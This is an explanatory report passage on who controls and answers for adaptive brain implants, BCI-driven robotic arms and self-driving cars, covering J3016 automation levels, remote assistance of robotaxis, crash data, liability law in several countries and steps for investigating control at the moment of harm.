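Deep brain stimulation treats Parkinson's disease by sending electrical pulses through electrodes in the brain. A conventional stimulator delivers the same current until someone changes the setting. In February 2025, Medtronic announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved an adaptive, or closed-loop, version of its Percept stimulator, which changes its current in response to brain activity (Medtronic, 2025).

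Patients who already had a Percept could use the new function, and Medtronic counted more than 40,000 people worldwide with the device. Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues (2024), in *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy*, describe the function as a latent capability that software unlocks. An implant can therefore start making its own adjustments years after the surgery, without another operation.

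The loop has five steps:

1. The electrodes that deliver the current also record the electrical activity around them, 250 times a second.
2. The implant calculates how strong that activity is in a narrow band of frequencies that the clinician chose for this patient. Activity in the band tends to rise as medication wears off and symptoms return.
3. It compares the result with one or two thresholds.
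4. If the signal stays above the upper threshold for long enough, the implant raises the current, and if it stays below the lower one, the implant reduces it.
5. The new current changes the brain's activity, which the electrodes measure again.

The slower of the two modes that Stanslaski and colleagues tested has two thresholds and holds the current steady while the signal is between them. By default, the current takes 2.5 minutes to rise and 5 minutes to fall. If the clinician has set limits of 2 and 3 milliamps, and the current takes the full 2.5 minutes to rise from one to the other, then 30 seconds of signal above the upper threshold raises it by a fifth of the range, from 2 to 2.2 milliamps. The faster mode has one threshold and can cover the whole range in a quarter of a second.

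The clinician finds these values by testing the patient. The upper current limit is the highest current that controls symptoms without serious side effects while the patient is off medication, and the lower limit is the lowest that still works while they are on it. For the slower mode, the clinician records the signal for 30 seconds at the lower current limit, with the patient again off medication. The average becomes the upper threshold. A second recording at the upper current limit gives the lower threshold.

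Medtronic's engineers also made choices that patients and clinicians probably don't think about. In the faster mode, a signal that crosses the threshold on one side of the brain changes the current on both sides. The current has a lower limit because in earlier experiments it could fall to zero, and symptoms sometimes returned.

The loop can also respond by mistake to electrical signals from movement and the heartbeat. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson’s disease* reports that this interference caused wrong adjustments among eight patients using the commercial system, and describes ways to program around it. Six of the eight still chose to keep the adaptive mode, but the patients knew which mode they had, so expectations may have affected their ratings. The larger trial behind the approval has the same problem. Medtronic's *Groundbreaking study published in the Journal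 of the American Medical Association* (2025) reports effectiveness, long-term safety and patient preference, but the *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* describe the comparisons with continuous stimulation as unblinded.

Participants in that trial could pause the adaptation whenever they felt it was working badly, which returned the stimulator to their old continuous settings. This let them override the algorithm, but only if they noticed that something was wrong.

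### When the current affects the wearer's judgment

In 2004, Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues described a Dutch patient whose implanted stimulator relieved his severe Parkinson's disease but made him manic. He could not be relied on to notice the mania, and he ran up large debts. Medication did not control it. With the stimulator off, he was mentally competent but so disabled that he needed a nursing home. His doctors asked him to choose while it was off, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital.

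The doctors were right to ask him while he was not manic, since a manic patient might have approved of the current because of its effect on him. But once the current made him manic, he could not supervise the treatment he had chosen. After such a decision, clinicians have to do the monitoring they would normally share with the patient.

Milder effects are harder to spot. In *Hold Your Horses*, Frank, Samanta and colleagues (2007) found that people with Parkinson's disease normally slowed down when choosing between two similarly good options, but did not when their stimulators were on. The electrodes were in the subthalamic nucleus, the target in 51 of the 68 patients Stanslaski and colleagues enrolled. Choosing between symbols on a screen in a laboratory is very different from making a reckless purchase, and some Parkinson's drugs can themselves cause gambling and overspending. It would therefore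 usually be hard to show that the current caused a particular decision.

Adaptive stimulation adds a practical difficulty, because the current at the time of the decision may differ from the current an hour later. The Percept's long-term record keeps ten-minute averages for at most 60 days. If someone checks it in that time, the record might show that stimulation was unusually high on the afternoon a person signed a contract, but it cannot show a change that lasted a second.

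### From imagined movement to moving arm

A BCI that drives a robotic arm has to work out an intended movement from the activity of brain cells. In a simple decoder, each recorded cell contributes to the arm's velocity in proportion to how far its firing rate is above or below its resting rate:

v = w₁ × (r₁ − b₁) + w₂ × (r₂ − b₂) + …

Here r is a cell's current firing rate, b is its resting rate and w is a weight that the software learned during calibration. Suppose the first cell normally fires 20 times a second and now fires 30 times, with a weight of 0.5 centimetres per second for each extra firing. The second cell normally fires 10 times a second and now fires 8 times, with a weight of −0.5. The first contributes 5 centimetres per second and the second contributes 1, so the arm moves left at 6 centimetres per second.

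The robot's software then calculates how each joint must turn to produce that movement. The user watches the arm and corrects it by imagining the next movement.

The decoder needs calibration because nobody knows its weights in advance. Barrow Neurological Institute's *Barrow Patient Begins to Reclaim Independence With Neuralink Robotic Arm* describes how Alex Conley, a mechanic paralysed in all four limbs, practised daily on virtual tasks while engineers from Neuralink, which makes his implant, improved the decoder. They sometimes retrained it overnight, and Conley said it worked "10 times better" after one such night. He can now turn on a light switch or open a door with the arm. He decides what he wants the arm to do, but Neuralink can change how the decoder translates his brain signals, even while he sleeps.

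Brain signals also drift. If the first cell's resting rate rises from 20 to 24 and the decoder still uses the old value, the arm will creep left at 2 centimetres per second even when the user intends no movement. UCSF (2025) reports that earlier such devices worked for only a day or two before they needed adjusting. Its researchers built a decoder that adapts to small changes in the brain, and with it a paralysed man grasped, moved and dropped objects with a robotic arm for seven months without adjustment. He depended less on engineers as a result, but the rule linking his thoughts to the arm can now change without anyone deciding to change it.

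Holding an object is a separate problem. *Multi-gesture drag-and-drop decoding in a 2D iBCI control task* found, in two people with implants, that hand gestures became much harder to tell apart once the person had sustained them for more than a second. An arm that relied on these signals might drop a glass while its user was still trying to grip it. The researchers added a second decoder that detects only whether the person is attempting any gesture.

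### Trials with very few people

Implanted BCIs for robotic arms remain experimental. *Control of Assistive Devices Via Brain-Computer Interface Technology*, the public record of the Neuralink study that Conley joined, lists three participants at one hospital and runs until 2031. *Distinct Neural Modes Carry Information About Attempted Grasp Timing and Force* reports that one participant in a long-running University of Pittsburgh trial was still providing data eight to nine years after surgery. Both people studied in that paper also have electrodes in the part of the brain that handles touch. The review *Brain–Computer Interfaces* describes how researchers stimulated this area in a paralysed man while he controlled an arm, so that he could feel contact as well as see it.

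The best evidence of long unsupervised use comes from implants used for speech and cursor control. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* describes a paralysed man who used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researchers present, and kept a full-time job. When he read out words from a screen, the decoder got more than 99% of them right. In daily use, he marked 92% of his sentences as at least mostly correct. A robotic arm's mistakes are harder to correct than a wrong word on a screen, because the arm may hit something before its user can react.

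Another approach avoids surgery and adds help from software. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes a study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, in which four people wore a cap that recorded brain activity through the scalp. Three had no movement impairment and the fourth was paralysed from the waist down. An AI "copilot" with a camera inferred what they were trying to do and helped them move a cursor to eight targets or use a robotic arm to reposition four blocks.

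All four participants were significantly faster with the copilot. The paralysed man used it to move the blocks in about six and a half minutes, a task he could not finish without it. Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025) reports that his cursor control improved fourfold.

One paralysed participant is too few to show how well this would work for others. He was also not typical of the people who most need a robotic arm, since someone paralysed from the waist down can usually move their hands. But if he could not finish the task without the copilot, it must have supplied an essential part of the control, so the questions about blended commands apply here too, and the human's signal is weaker and noisier.

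### How a 99% accurate decoder can often be wrong

A hypothetical BCI checks for a command every six seconds, or 600 times an hour. In one hour, the user intends 20 commands, and the decoder detects 95% of them, or 19. It also falsely detects a command in 1% of the other 580 checks, or about 6. The arm therefore makes about 25 movements, roughly a quarter of them unintended.

The decoder still classified about 593 of the 600 windows correctly, so its maker could truthfully advertise it as 99% accurate. The unintended share is high because the user gives no commands for most of the hour, so the decoder has many chances to make a false detection.

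| What changes | Intended movements | Unintended movements | Share unintended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19 | 5.8 | 23% |
| The decoder detects every command | 20 | 5.8 | 22% |
| False activations fall to 0.1% | 19 | 0.6 | 3% |
| The user gives 100 commands an hour | 95 | 5 | 5% |
| The decoder checks ten times a second | 19 | 360 | 95% |

These figures are invented, and a real arm that checks ten times a second would need a far lower error rate or some way to confirm commands. But to decide whether to sit near a child with the arm switched on, Conley or any other user needs to know how many unintended movements to expect in an hour, which is six in this example, rather than just that the arm is 99% accurate.

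### Whether the arm's movement is the user's act

Suppose a user deliberately makes the arm swing out and break a carer's glasses. Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu argue in *When Thinking is Doing* (2020) that there is little reason to treat this act differently just because no muscle moved, and that people should generally treat action through a BCI as conventional action. They want the law to widen its usual definition of an act as a willed bodily movement, since otherwise someone could commit an assault with a robotic arm and claim not to have acted.

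They also accept that some cases differ, because users have limited control over their own brain states and may be unable to foresee what the device will do. Steinert, Bublitz and colleagues (2019), in *Doing Things with Thoughts*, give these differences more weight. They think the law should count only some BCI-mediated events as actions, and they call for finer distinctions between kinds of control.

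Most people can picture themselves slapping a rude visitor while keeping their hand still. The man in the UCSF study moved his robotic arm by imagining movements, so for a user like him, a vivid thought might be enough to move it. The decoder would have read his brain correctly, even though he might never have decided to slap anyone. Treating this as an ordinary assault would come close to punishing a thought. A separate confirmation signal would help because the user could again have an impulse without acting on it.

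The six false activations are easier to judge as acts, because the user neither intended nor imagined them. Any blame would have to come from an earlier choice. In a close parallel, *People v. Decina* (1956), New York's highest court allowed the prosecution of a driver who killed four children when he had an epileptic seizure at the wheel. He could not control the car during the seizure, but he had chosen to drive knowing he was prone to seizures.

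A BCI user who knows about the six movements and brings the arm close to someone's face seems to be in a similar position. If the research team told them only that the decoder was 99% accurate, the team is mostly to blame. The comparison with driving is also rather harsh on someone who needs the arm to eat, because they can't avoid the risk as easily as a driver who could take a bus. It would usually be fairer to expect the maker to limit the arm's speed and force than to expect the user to give up the arm.

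An investigator cannot tell from any of this whether the movement that broke the glasses was intended, and the decoder's output looks the same either way. On the invented figures, a movement picked at random has a 77% chance of having been intended, which is weak evidence about any particular movement.

### Suing the maker of an approved implant

American patients who blame the device itself face an unusual obstacle. A doctor inflated a balloon catheter in Charles Riegel's artery beyond its rated pressure. The catheter burst, and Riegel needed emergency surgery. He and his wife sued Medtronic over the catheter's design, labelling and manufacture, but the Supreme Court ruled against them 8–1 in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008).

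The reason was a federal law that bars states from setting safety requirements for medical devices that differ from or add to the federal ones. The catheter had gone through premarket approval, in which the FDA examines a high-risk device's safety and effectiveness in detail. The court held that a jury verdict under state law would in effect impose an additional requirement. Justice Scalia argued that a jury sees the patient a device injured but not the patients it helped. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, did not believe Congress had meant to take away most injured patients' right to compensation.

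The ruling does not protect every device. Many reach the market through a less demanding process called 510(k) clearance, usually by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. The court had already allowed suits over a device cleared this way in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996). Yang and colleagues, who proposed the levels of autonomy for medical robots, cite a survey in which bringing a device to market cost about $31 million on average through clearance and $94 million through premarket approval. Surgical robots have generally gone through clearance. The suit over Fred Taylor's operation with the da Vinci would have been much harder to bring if that robot had needed premarket approval.

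The FDA reviewed the design of adaptive brain stimulation and approved it, rather than merely clearing it. A patient who thinks the faster mode should never have linked the two sides of the brain therefore probably could not sue over that choice. They could still sue if the company broke a federal requirement that is matched by a duty under state law, for example by building the implant differently from the approved version. They could also sue a clinician who set the limits carelessly.

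Medtronic stopped selling its Sprint Fidelis defibrillator wires in 2007 because they could fracture, which sometimes caused repeated, unnecessary shocks. In 2010 a federal appeals court applied this protection, relying on *Riegel*, and upheld the dismissal of patients' claims, although Medtronic agreed to a settlement that same month. The wearers had no control over the shocks and very little legal recourse against the company that designed the wire. Under Europe's strict product liability, approval gives makers no comparable protection.

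### UNESCO's recommendation on neurotechnology

UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. Smedley (2025) calls it the first global framework of its kind and says it entered into force on 12 November, but Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* notes that it is not legally binding. Under the Recommendation, governments, research organisations and companies should protect human rights from a product's design to its disposal. An injured wearer could not sue under it, though a legislature or ethics committee might use it to decide what to require of a maker.

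The end of a product's life matters because a wearer may depend on a company for longer than the company survives. Strickland and Harris reported in *Their Bionic Eyes Are Now Obsolete and Unsupported* (2022) that Second Sight had stopped supporting its artificial vision implant after running into financial trouble. The device, which gave blind people a limited form of sight, had been implanted in more than 350 people. Some could keep using theirs until it broke, but they had no assurance that anyone would repair it.

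## Self-driving vehicles and the people who remain in the loop

A passenger in a driverless taxi depends on a company to keep the machine working, much as the wearer of an implant does. So do nearby cyclists and pedestrians, who never chose to. Even when nobody in the car is driving, people elsewhere have decided which streets it can use and how it should respond to a cyclist, and others are waiting to help if it gets stuck.

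J3016, the ISO/SAE taxonomy of driving automation, which runs from level 0 to level 5, is the usual starting point for working out who does what. The current edition dates from September 2026.

### The driving task, its conditions and its fallback

J3016 calls the moment-to-moment work of driving the dynamic driving task. It consists mainly of steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what happens there. Choosing a destination is not part of it, so a passenger who types in an address is not driving.

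The maker designs each automated feature for particular conditions, which J3016 calls its operational design domain. One feature might work only in motorway traffic jams, while another might work on any mapped street in a city unless it is snowing.

The fallback is the response required from a person or the driving system when the system fails or, in some cases, when the car leaves the conditions the system was designed for. A person may take over the driving, or the person or the system may bring the car to a minimal risk condition, usually a stable stop in a place where a crash is less likely. FAME's *Dynamic driving task fallback* (2024), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, treats driving and fallback as distinct functions. A system might drive well on a motorway but be unable to get the car to the hard shoulder after a sensor fails.

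Stopping carries minimal risk only compared with driving on. Walford (2026) writes in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* that a power cut in December 2025 stalled nearly 1,600 robotaxis run by Waymo, the largest American operator. One stopped car is usually a nuisance, but hundreds could delay an ambulance.

### Deriving the six levels

The level depends on who performs each part of the driving task, who performs the fallback, and whether the system works everywhere.

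| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system, one each | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3 | System | System | A person ready to take over | Limited conditions |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
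| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a person could drive |

The biggest change for the person comes between levels 2 and 3. At level 2 the car may steer, brake and accelerate for an hour without help, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time. At level 3 the person can stop watching but has to remain able to drive. According to *Level of Driving Automation*, a table from the law firm Simmons Wavelength, they must respond in time to requests to intervene and to failures in the vehicle. A burst tyre, for instance, might be obvious to the person before the system issues an alert.

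Taking over the driving can be hard for someone who has been reading. If a car travelling at 100 km/h gives ten seconds' notice, the person has to work out what is happening while the car covers 278 metres.

At level 4 the car may still ask someone to take over, but it must reach a minimal risk condition if nobody does. The distinction between levels 3 and 4 caused enough confusion that SAE International (2021) listed its clarification among the main changes in that year's edition. Today's robotaxis are designed for level 4. A level 5 car could drive anywhere, and in any weather, that a human driver could.

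### The level describes the design

A J3016 level describes the roles that a car's design gives the driver and the system, not how well they perform them. A driver who ignores the road while using level 1 cruise control still has the driver's role, even though they are neglecting it. A level 4 car that runs red lights drives badly but is still level 4, and a level 2 system does not move up a level by never making a mistake. ISO and SAE state that J3016 is not a safety standard.

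A car's automation level indicates little about its safety, as claims about Waymo show. The company reports that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas. Walford cites a Hunter College analysis that found Waymo's rate of serious crashes to be 1.5 times that of New York City's for-hire drivers. The two comparisons use different groups of human drivers, so they do not directly contradict each other, but knowing that the cars are level 4 does not help a reader choose between them.

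As with other robots that change modes, the automation level depends on the feature in use, so a car can be at level 2 on the motorway and level 0 a minute later. Automatic emergency braking does not count towards the level because it acts only for a moment.

Brad Templeton, a consultant who had worked on Google's self-driving car, called for SAE to scrap its levels of driving automation in *NHTSA/SAE's "levels" of robocars may be contributing to highway deaths* (Robohub, 2018), published soon after fatal crashes involving Uber and Tesla vehicles. He objected mainly that numbered levels make driver assistance look like an early stage of self-driving, when the two are different technologies. A driver who believes they have "almost a robocar" may stop watching the road. The technologies did not arrive in the order of the levels either, since a slow driverless shuttle was in commercial service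 before any level 2 car.

Templeton also objected to defining a car by what the human does, which he compared to defining the first cars by what the horse did. He wanted to separate driver assistance completely from self-driving and to sort self-driving cars by where they can operate, such as on motorways or slow city streets. He considered level 3 a stopgap and thought a handover at speed was dangerous.

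He was probably right that the level numbers mislead people. Partly at his urging, SAE had already added a statement that the numbers do not indicate an order, but few drivers read the standard. His claim about deaths is harder to assess, because he offered an argument but no data, and he himself said the levels played a small role.

Templeton's objection to classifying by human role is less convincing. ISO/SAE intended the levels to clarify what the human driver has to do, and to describe systems without prescribing their design. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024) recounts that the standard began as a common technical vocabulary and only later expanded to cover human roles. For someone judging a crash, what the design required of the person matters at least as much as the type of road. J3016 also reserves the term "automated driving system" for levels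 3 to 5, which partly provides the separation he wanted.

### Who has control when nobody is driving

At levels 4 and 5 the system performs the whole driving task, but several people still control parts of the trip.

| Party | Decides beforehand | Can still do during a trip |
|---|---|---|
| Software maker | How the car detects and responds to things on the road, and the conditions in which it may drive | Little on that trip, though an update can change every car in the fleet |
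| Fleet operator | Which streets and hours to serve, how to maintain the cars, how many remote staff to employ | Close an area, take cars out of service, send someone to a stuck car |
| Remote staff | Usually nothing | Answer the car's questions or suggest a path; at some companies, drive it slowly |
| Passenger | Whether to go, and where | Typically change the destination, ask to stop, or speak to staff |

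One company often fills the first two roles, as Waymo does. The passenger is the only person in the car but has the least control of the four over how it moves.

The fleet operator's decisions are easy to overlook because they take effect long before a crash. If an operator keeps its cars running in fog that the maker didn't design them for, the software may work as intended until it fails to detect someone.

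### Advising a car and driving it

In remote driving, a person outside the vehicle performs at least part of the driving task in real time. In remote assistance, the person provides information or advice while the system keeps driving. The 2021 edition of J3016 introduced terms for remote support, and American operators now rely heavily on the distinction.

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they used remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, answered that its specialists can advise a truck, for example about an unusual road closure, but cannot steer, brake or accelerate it. If nobody answers its request, the truck is supposed to make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as leaving the motorway.

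Waymo's letter of 17 February describes a similar arrangement. A car sends a question to remote staff when it meets an ambiguous situation, and its software can accept or reject the answer. The staff do not watch the cars continuously. Waymo reported about 70 of them on duty at any time for more than 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles each, so they could hardly be driving the cars or even watching them closely.

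About half of these workers are in the Philippines. The median one-way delay is 250 milliseconds for staff abroad and 150 for those in the United States. In both cases, the round-trip delay would exceed Germany's 200-millisecond limit for remote driving, but delay matters much less when the car is still monitoring the road and can brake by itself.

Waymo has one narrow exception. If a car stops in a lane next to the shoulder of a high-speed road, a specially trained worker in the United States can "prompt" it to move forward a short distance at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo said it had never used this tool outside training. Using it could arguably count as remote driving, because the worker would decide that the car should move and, at least roughly, in which direction.

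Tesla gives its remote staff more power. In a letter dated 26 March, it said they may take direct control of a car as a last resort, starting from a standstill and at no more than 10 mph. Tesla argues that this moves a badly placed car without waiting for someone to drive out to it, which helps if the car is blocking a fire engine. But the remote worker is the driver while doing this, and an investigator should examine the camera view, the delay and the training, as with any other teleoperated machine.

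When a stopped robotaxi pulls away, bystanders cannot tell whether a remote worker has approved the car's own plan or is steering it. Only the company's log shows which happened. Waymo and Tesla both told Markey that they record every session.

### Five crashes with a remote driver

American operators must report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. The news site Electrek analysed Tesla's reports in October 2026 and found that a remote worker had taken control in five of the 36 robotaxi crashes. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* gives details of most of the five, and Walford gives the speed of the Houston crash.

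| When and where | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | A metal fence, after mounting the kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | A construction barrier | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | A tree stump | 2 mph |
| August 2026, Dallas | A parked SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026, Austin | A dumpster | 1 mph |

All five speeds are below Tesla's 10 mph limit, which probably kept the damage small. The limit reduces the force of a collision but does not improve the worker's view of the kerb.

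In Houston, the car had stopped on a dead-end street. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) quotes Tesla's statement that the car entered a grassy slope "while the ADS [automated driving system] was being supported remotely". Tesla recorded the driver type as remote, although "supported" could also describe advice. It had not recorded the two earlier crashes that way, so a search for remote drivers using that field alone would have missed both.

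Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that a safety monitor was behind the wheel in both of the earlier crashes. Each monitor could presumably have braked, so an investigator would want to know whether they realised where the remote worker was taking the car, and whether they had been told to leave the driving to the worker.

The five crashes do not give a crash rate for remote driving, because Tesla does not publish how often remote staff took control or how far they drove. Five crashes would be alarming in 50 takeovers but much less so in 50,000. Remote staff also tend to take over cars that are already stuck in awkward places, where any driver would be more likely to scrape something.

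Five of the 36 crashes involved remote staff, but this does not mean that they caused 14% of the harm. The 36 include cases in which another vehicle reversed into the robotaxi, and the remote crashes were mostly very slow. NHTSA warns that its figures are not adjusted for how many vehicles a company runs or how far they travel, so they cannot show which company is safer. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* adds that reports may be incomplete or unverified.

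The total may already be out of date. In November, Loynds (2026) wrote in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* about eight crashes in the two months since the Cybercab's service began.

Markey had asked each company to describe any crash or near miss in which remote staff played a part. Motional said it had had none. Waymo declined to give details in a public letter, citing confidentiality. Tesla also did not answer, although two of the five crashes had happened by then.

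### Waymo and the school buses

Remote advice can contribute to a dangerous maneuver even if the adviser never steers the car. In most of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be about to cross. In Austin in 2026, a Waymo car stopped behind such a bus, received help from a remote worker in Michigan, and then passed the bus while its stop arms were still out.

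International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an investigation into 2,895 Waymo vehicles on 6 November. Waymo had already recalled its software over school buses and said it had finished the update by 17 November 2025, but most of the incidents under investigation happened after that date. The Austin school district documented 19 illegal passes during the 2025 school year. NHTSA is still examining whether the recall fixed the problem.

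All seven companies told Senator Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. His office responded that a federal investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board into an incident involving a Waymo vehicle "casts doubt on this claim". The companies' claim is easier to believe when the car can check the advice with its own sensors. If a worker suggests a path and the car detects a cyclist on it, the software can wait, and Waymo has published a video of one of its cars doing this. But a car might ask whether the bus ahead has its stop signals on because its sensors have not settled the question. If the worker wrongly says no, the car may have little basis for rejecting the answer.

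In that case the system would still have performed the entire driving task, and the worker's part would still count as assistance under J3016. But the worker would have supplied the wrong information on which the movement depended. The developer would also have to explain why it let one quick answer remove a precaution that protects children. Most of the 19 passes in Austin may have involved no remote worker, which would suggest that the software was at fault.

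### How three legal systems name a responsible party

If nobody is driving, prosecutors have nobody to charge under a traffic law written for drivers. Britain, Germany and California have each dealt with this by assigning duties to particular people or companies before anything goes wrong.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 defines autonomous travel without using the SAE levels. A vehicle travels autonomously if equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A system that needs constant monitoring therefore fails the test, regardless of what its maker calls it.

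The company behind an approved feature becomes the authorised self-driving entity. It must ensure that the vehicle keeps driving safely and legally, and can face penalties if it does not. Some features need a person on board who can take over, called the user-in-charge. While the feature is on, that person generally commits no offence through the way the car drives. If the car speeds, for instance, the company is responsible. The user-in-charge still has duties such as insuring the car, and loses the protection if they do not take over within the time a handover request allows.

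For journeys without a user-in-charge, the Act requires a licensed operator to detect and respond to problems. The authorised entity answers for the driving and the licensed operator for supervising the journey, though one company can be both. An injured person would normally claim from the vehicle's insurer, which can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The government has said it aims to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

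Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas. The law requires a technical supervisor, who must be a person rather than a company. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle continuously and does not steer it, unlike the remote drivers in Germany's newer regulation. When the vehicle cannot continue within the traffic rules, it proposes a manoeuvre, and the supervisor decides whether to approve it. The supervisor must also switch off the driving function when necessary.

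The German law requires the vehicle to check any manoeuvre the supervisor orders and to block it if it would endanger people. American companies voluntarily promise a similar safeguard. Under the German law, the vehicle's keeper must ensure that someone carries out the supervisor's duties. The keeper is also strictly liable for injuries, as with remotely driven cars.

In California, a company needs permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test or deploy driverless cars, and a separate permit from the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. The vehicle code defines the operator as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, whoever caused the system to engage. Even with that definition, a police officer who stopped an empty car had nobody to ticket.

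Since July 2026, California's AB 1777 has allowed officers to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer. The law sets no fixed fine, but the Department can restrict or withdraw a permit. Manufacturers must also keep an emergency telephone line staffed and direct their cars away from an emergency area within two minutes of an official request. Another California rule, cited in Zoox's letter to Markey, covers the training of remote operators.

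The German approach has the advantage that one identifiable person can switch the vehicle off. It also risks making that person an easy target for blame, even though they may have had only a few seconds and a camera image to base a decision on. The British approach puts more responsibility on the company that can change the software, which seems fairer for faults in the driving itself. California's notices also go to a company, but they state only that the car broke a rule, so someone still has to find out why.

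### Level 2 in court: *Benavides v. Tesla*

None of these rules for driverless cars relieves someone using a level 2 system of the duty to drive. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

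McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control, so he was controlling the speed while the car steered. This is arguably closer to level 1 than level 2. Tesla argued that he alone was responsible because he had taken over the speed and stopped looking at the road.

Benavides's family and Angulo argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, had done too little to keep them attentive, and had encouraged them to trust Autopilot too much. McGee testified that he had expected the system to brake for an obstacle. The argument that he had misunderstood his role is similar to Templeton's worry about level 2.

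In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Tesla's total was about $243 million. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs before the trial.

In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had said it would appeal, so the damages and the division of fault could still change.

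The 67% is one jury's judgement about one crash, and does not measure how much of the driving McGee did. He had the driver's role throughout, and the jury evidently thought he bore most of the blame for the crash because he neglected that role. It also held Tesla partly responsible because its car made the role easier to neglect.

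## Establishing who was in control when harm occurred

A delivery robot can drive itself down a corridor and be under a remote helper's control ten seconds later. If it injures someone, the investigator has to find out whether the robot or the helper was in control then, which is often less obvious than the company's description of the robot suggests.

Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues call this kind of switching "variable autonomy" in *Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics* (2024). They reviewed 42 papers and found that research had come to focus on who starts a change, why and when. Few if any studies had linked such changes to responsibility.

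Investigators can use the distinction between shared and traded control, which has been traced to Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report. In traded control, the human and the computer take turns, so the investigator looks for the moment control passed between them. If control was shared, there may be no such moment, and the investigator needs a record of both the human's and the computer's commands.

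### Six steps

1. **Fix the mode from the logs.** The investigator should do this for at least the last half minute as well as the instant of contact, because control may have passed a fraction of a second earlier.
2. **List every handover.** The list should include requests that nobody answered and handovers that went smoothly, since a smooth one shows how fast this person could respond.
3. **Compare the time the person had with the time they needed.** The time they had runs from when they could first have noticed the danger to the last moment when acting would have helped. The time they needed covers noticing, deciding, moving a hand or foot, and any delay in the link.
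4. **Establish what the person could see, hear and feel.** This depends on the lighting, the camera and the alerts, and on where the person was looking.
5. **Ask whether any available action would have changed the outcome.** A slower collision counts as a change, because it might have left someone alive.
6. **Ask who set those conditions.** Someone chose the camera, the wording of the alert and the number of robots each worker looks after. A control table, if one exists, should already name them.

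An investigator who stops after the first step will tend to name whoever touched the controls last.

### Records, and the rules that require them

The first two steps need time-stamped records of the mode. A handover involves several times: when the machine requested it, when the person accepted, when the person's commands began to take effect, and when the machine's commands stopped taking effect. A single "handover" entry in the log doesn't show the gaps between them. If the robot and a remote console keep separate logs, their clocks must also be synchronized, since half a second can determine whether the person had a chance to react.

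The later steps require records of the commands from both the human and the machine, the alerts, the picture on the operator's screen and the software version. The operator's own account is a poor substitute for these records. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) reports experiments in which people's sense of their own responsibility did not depend mainly on how much they had actually contributed.

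The clearest logging requirements are for road vehicles. Section 63a of Germany's Road Traffic Act requires cars with highly or fully automated functions to store the time and position whenever control passes between driver and system, the system prompts the driver to take over, or a fault occurs. These records are normally kept for six months, or three years after an accident. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane-keeping, requires similar recording. Such records help with the first two steps but contain little information about what the driver could see.

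In the United States, NHTSA's standing order on crash reporting covers crashes in which the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company can't avoid reporting a crash just because a person grabbed the wheel at the last moment. The report form has a field for the type of operator, such as a person in the vehicle, a remote one or none. The field's accuracy depends on what the company enters, and Tesla did not mark its first two remote-control crashes as remote.

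Recording requirements are weaker for machines that don't operate on roads. The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, covers machines with self-evolving behaviour that are designed to work at varying levels of autonomy. Their makers must ensure that the software's safety-related decisions can be recorded, and the data must be kept for a year. But the data is meant to let authorities check that the machine complies, so an injured person may have to fight for access.

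### Tempe, 18 March 2018

Just before 10 p.m., a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. Uber's experimental driving system was on. An employee, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat and was there to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

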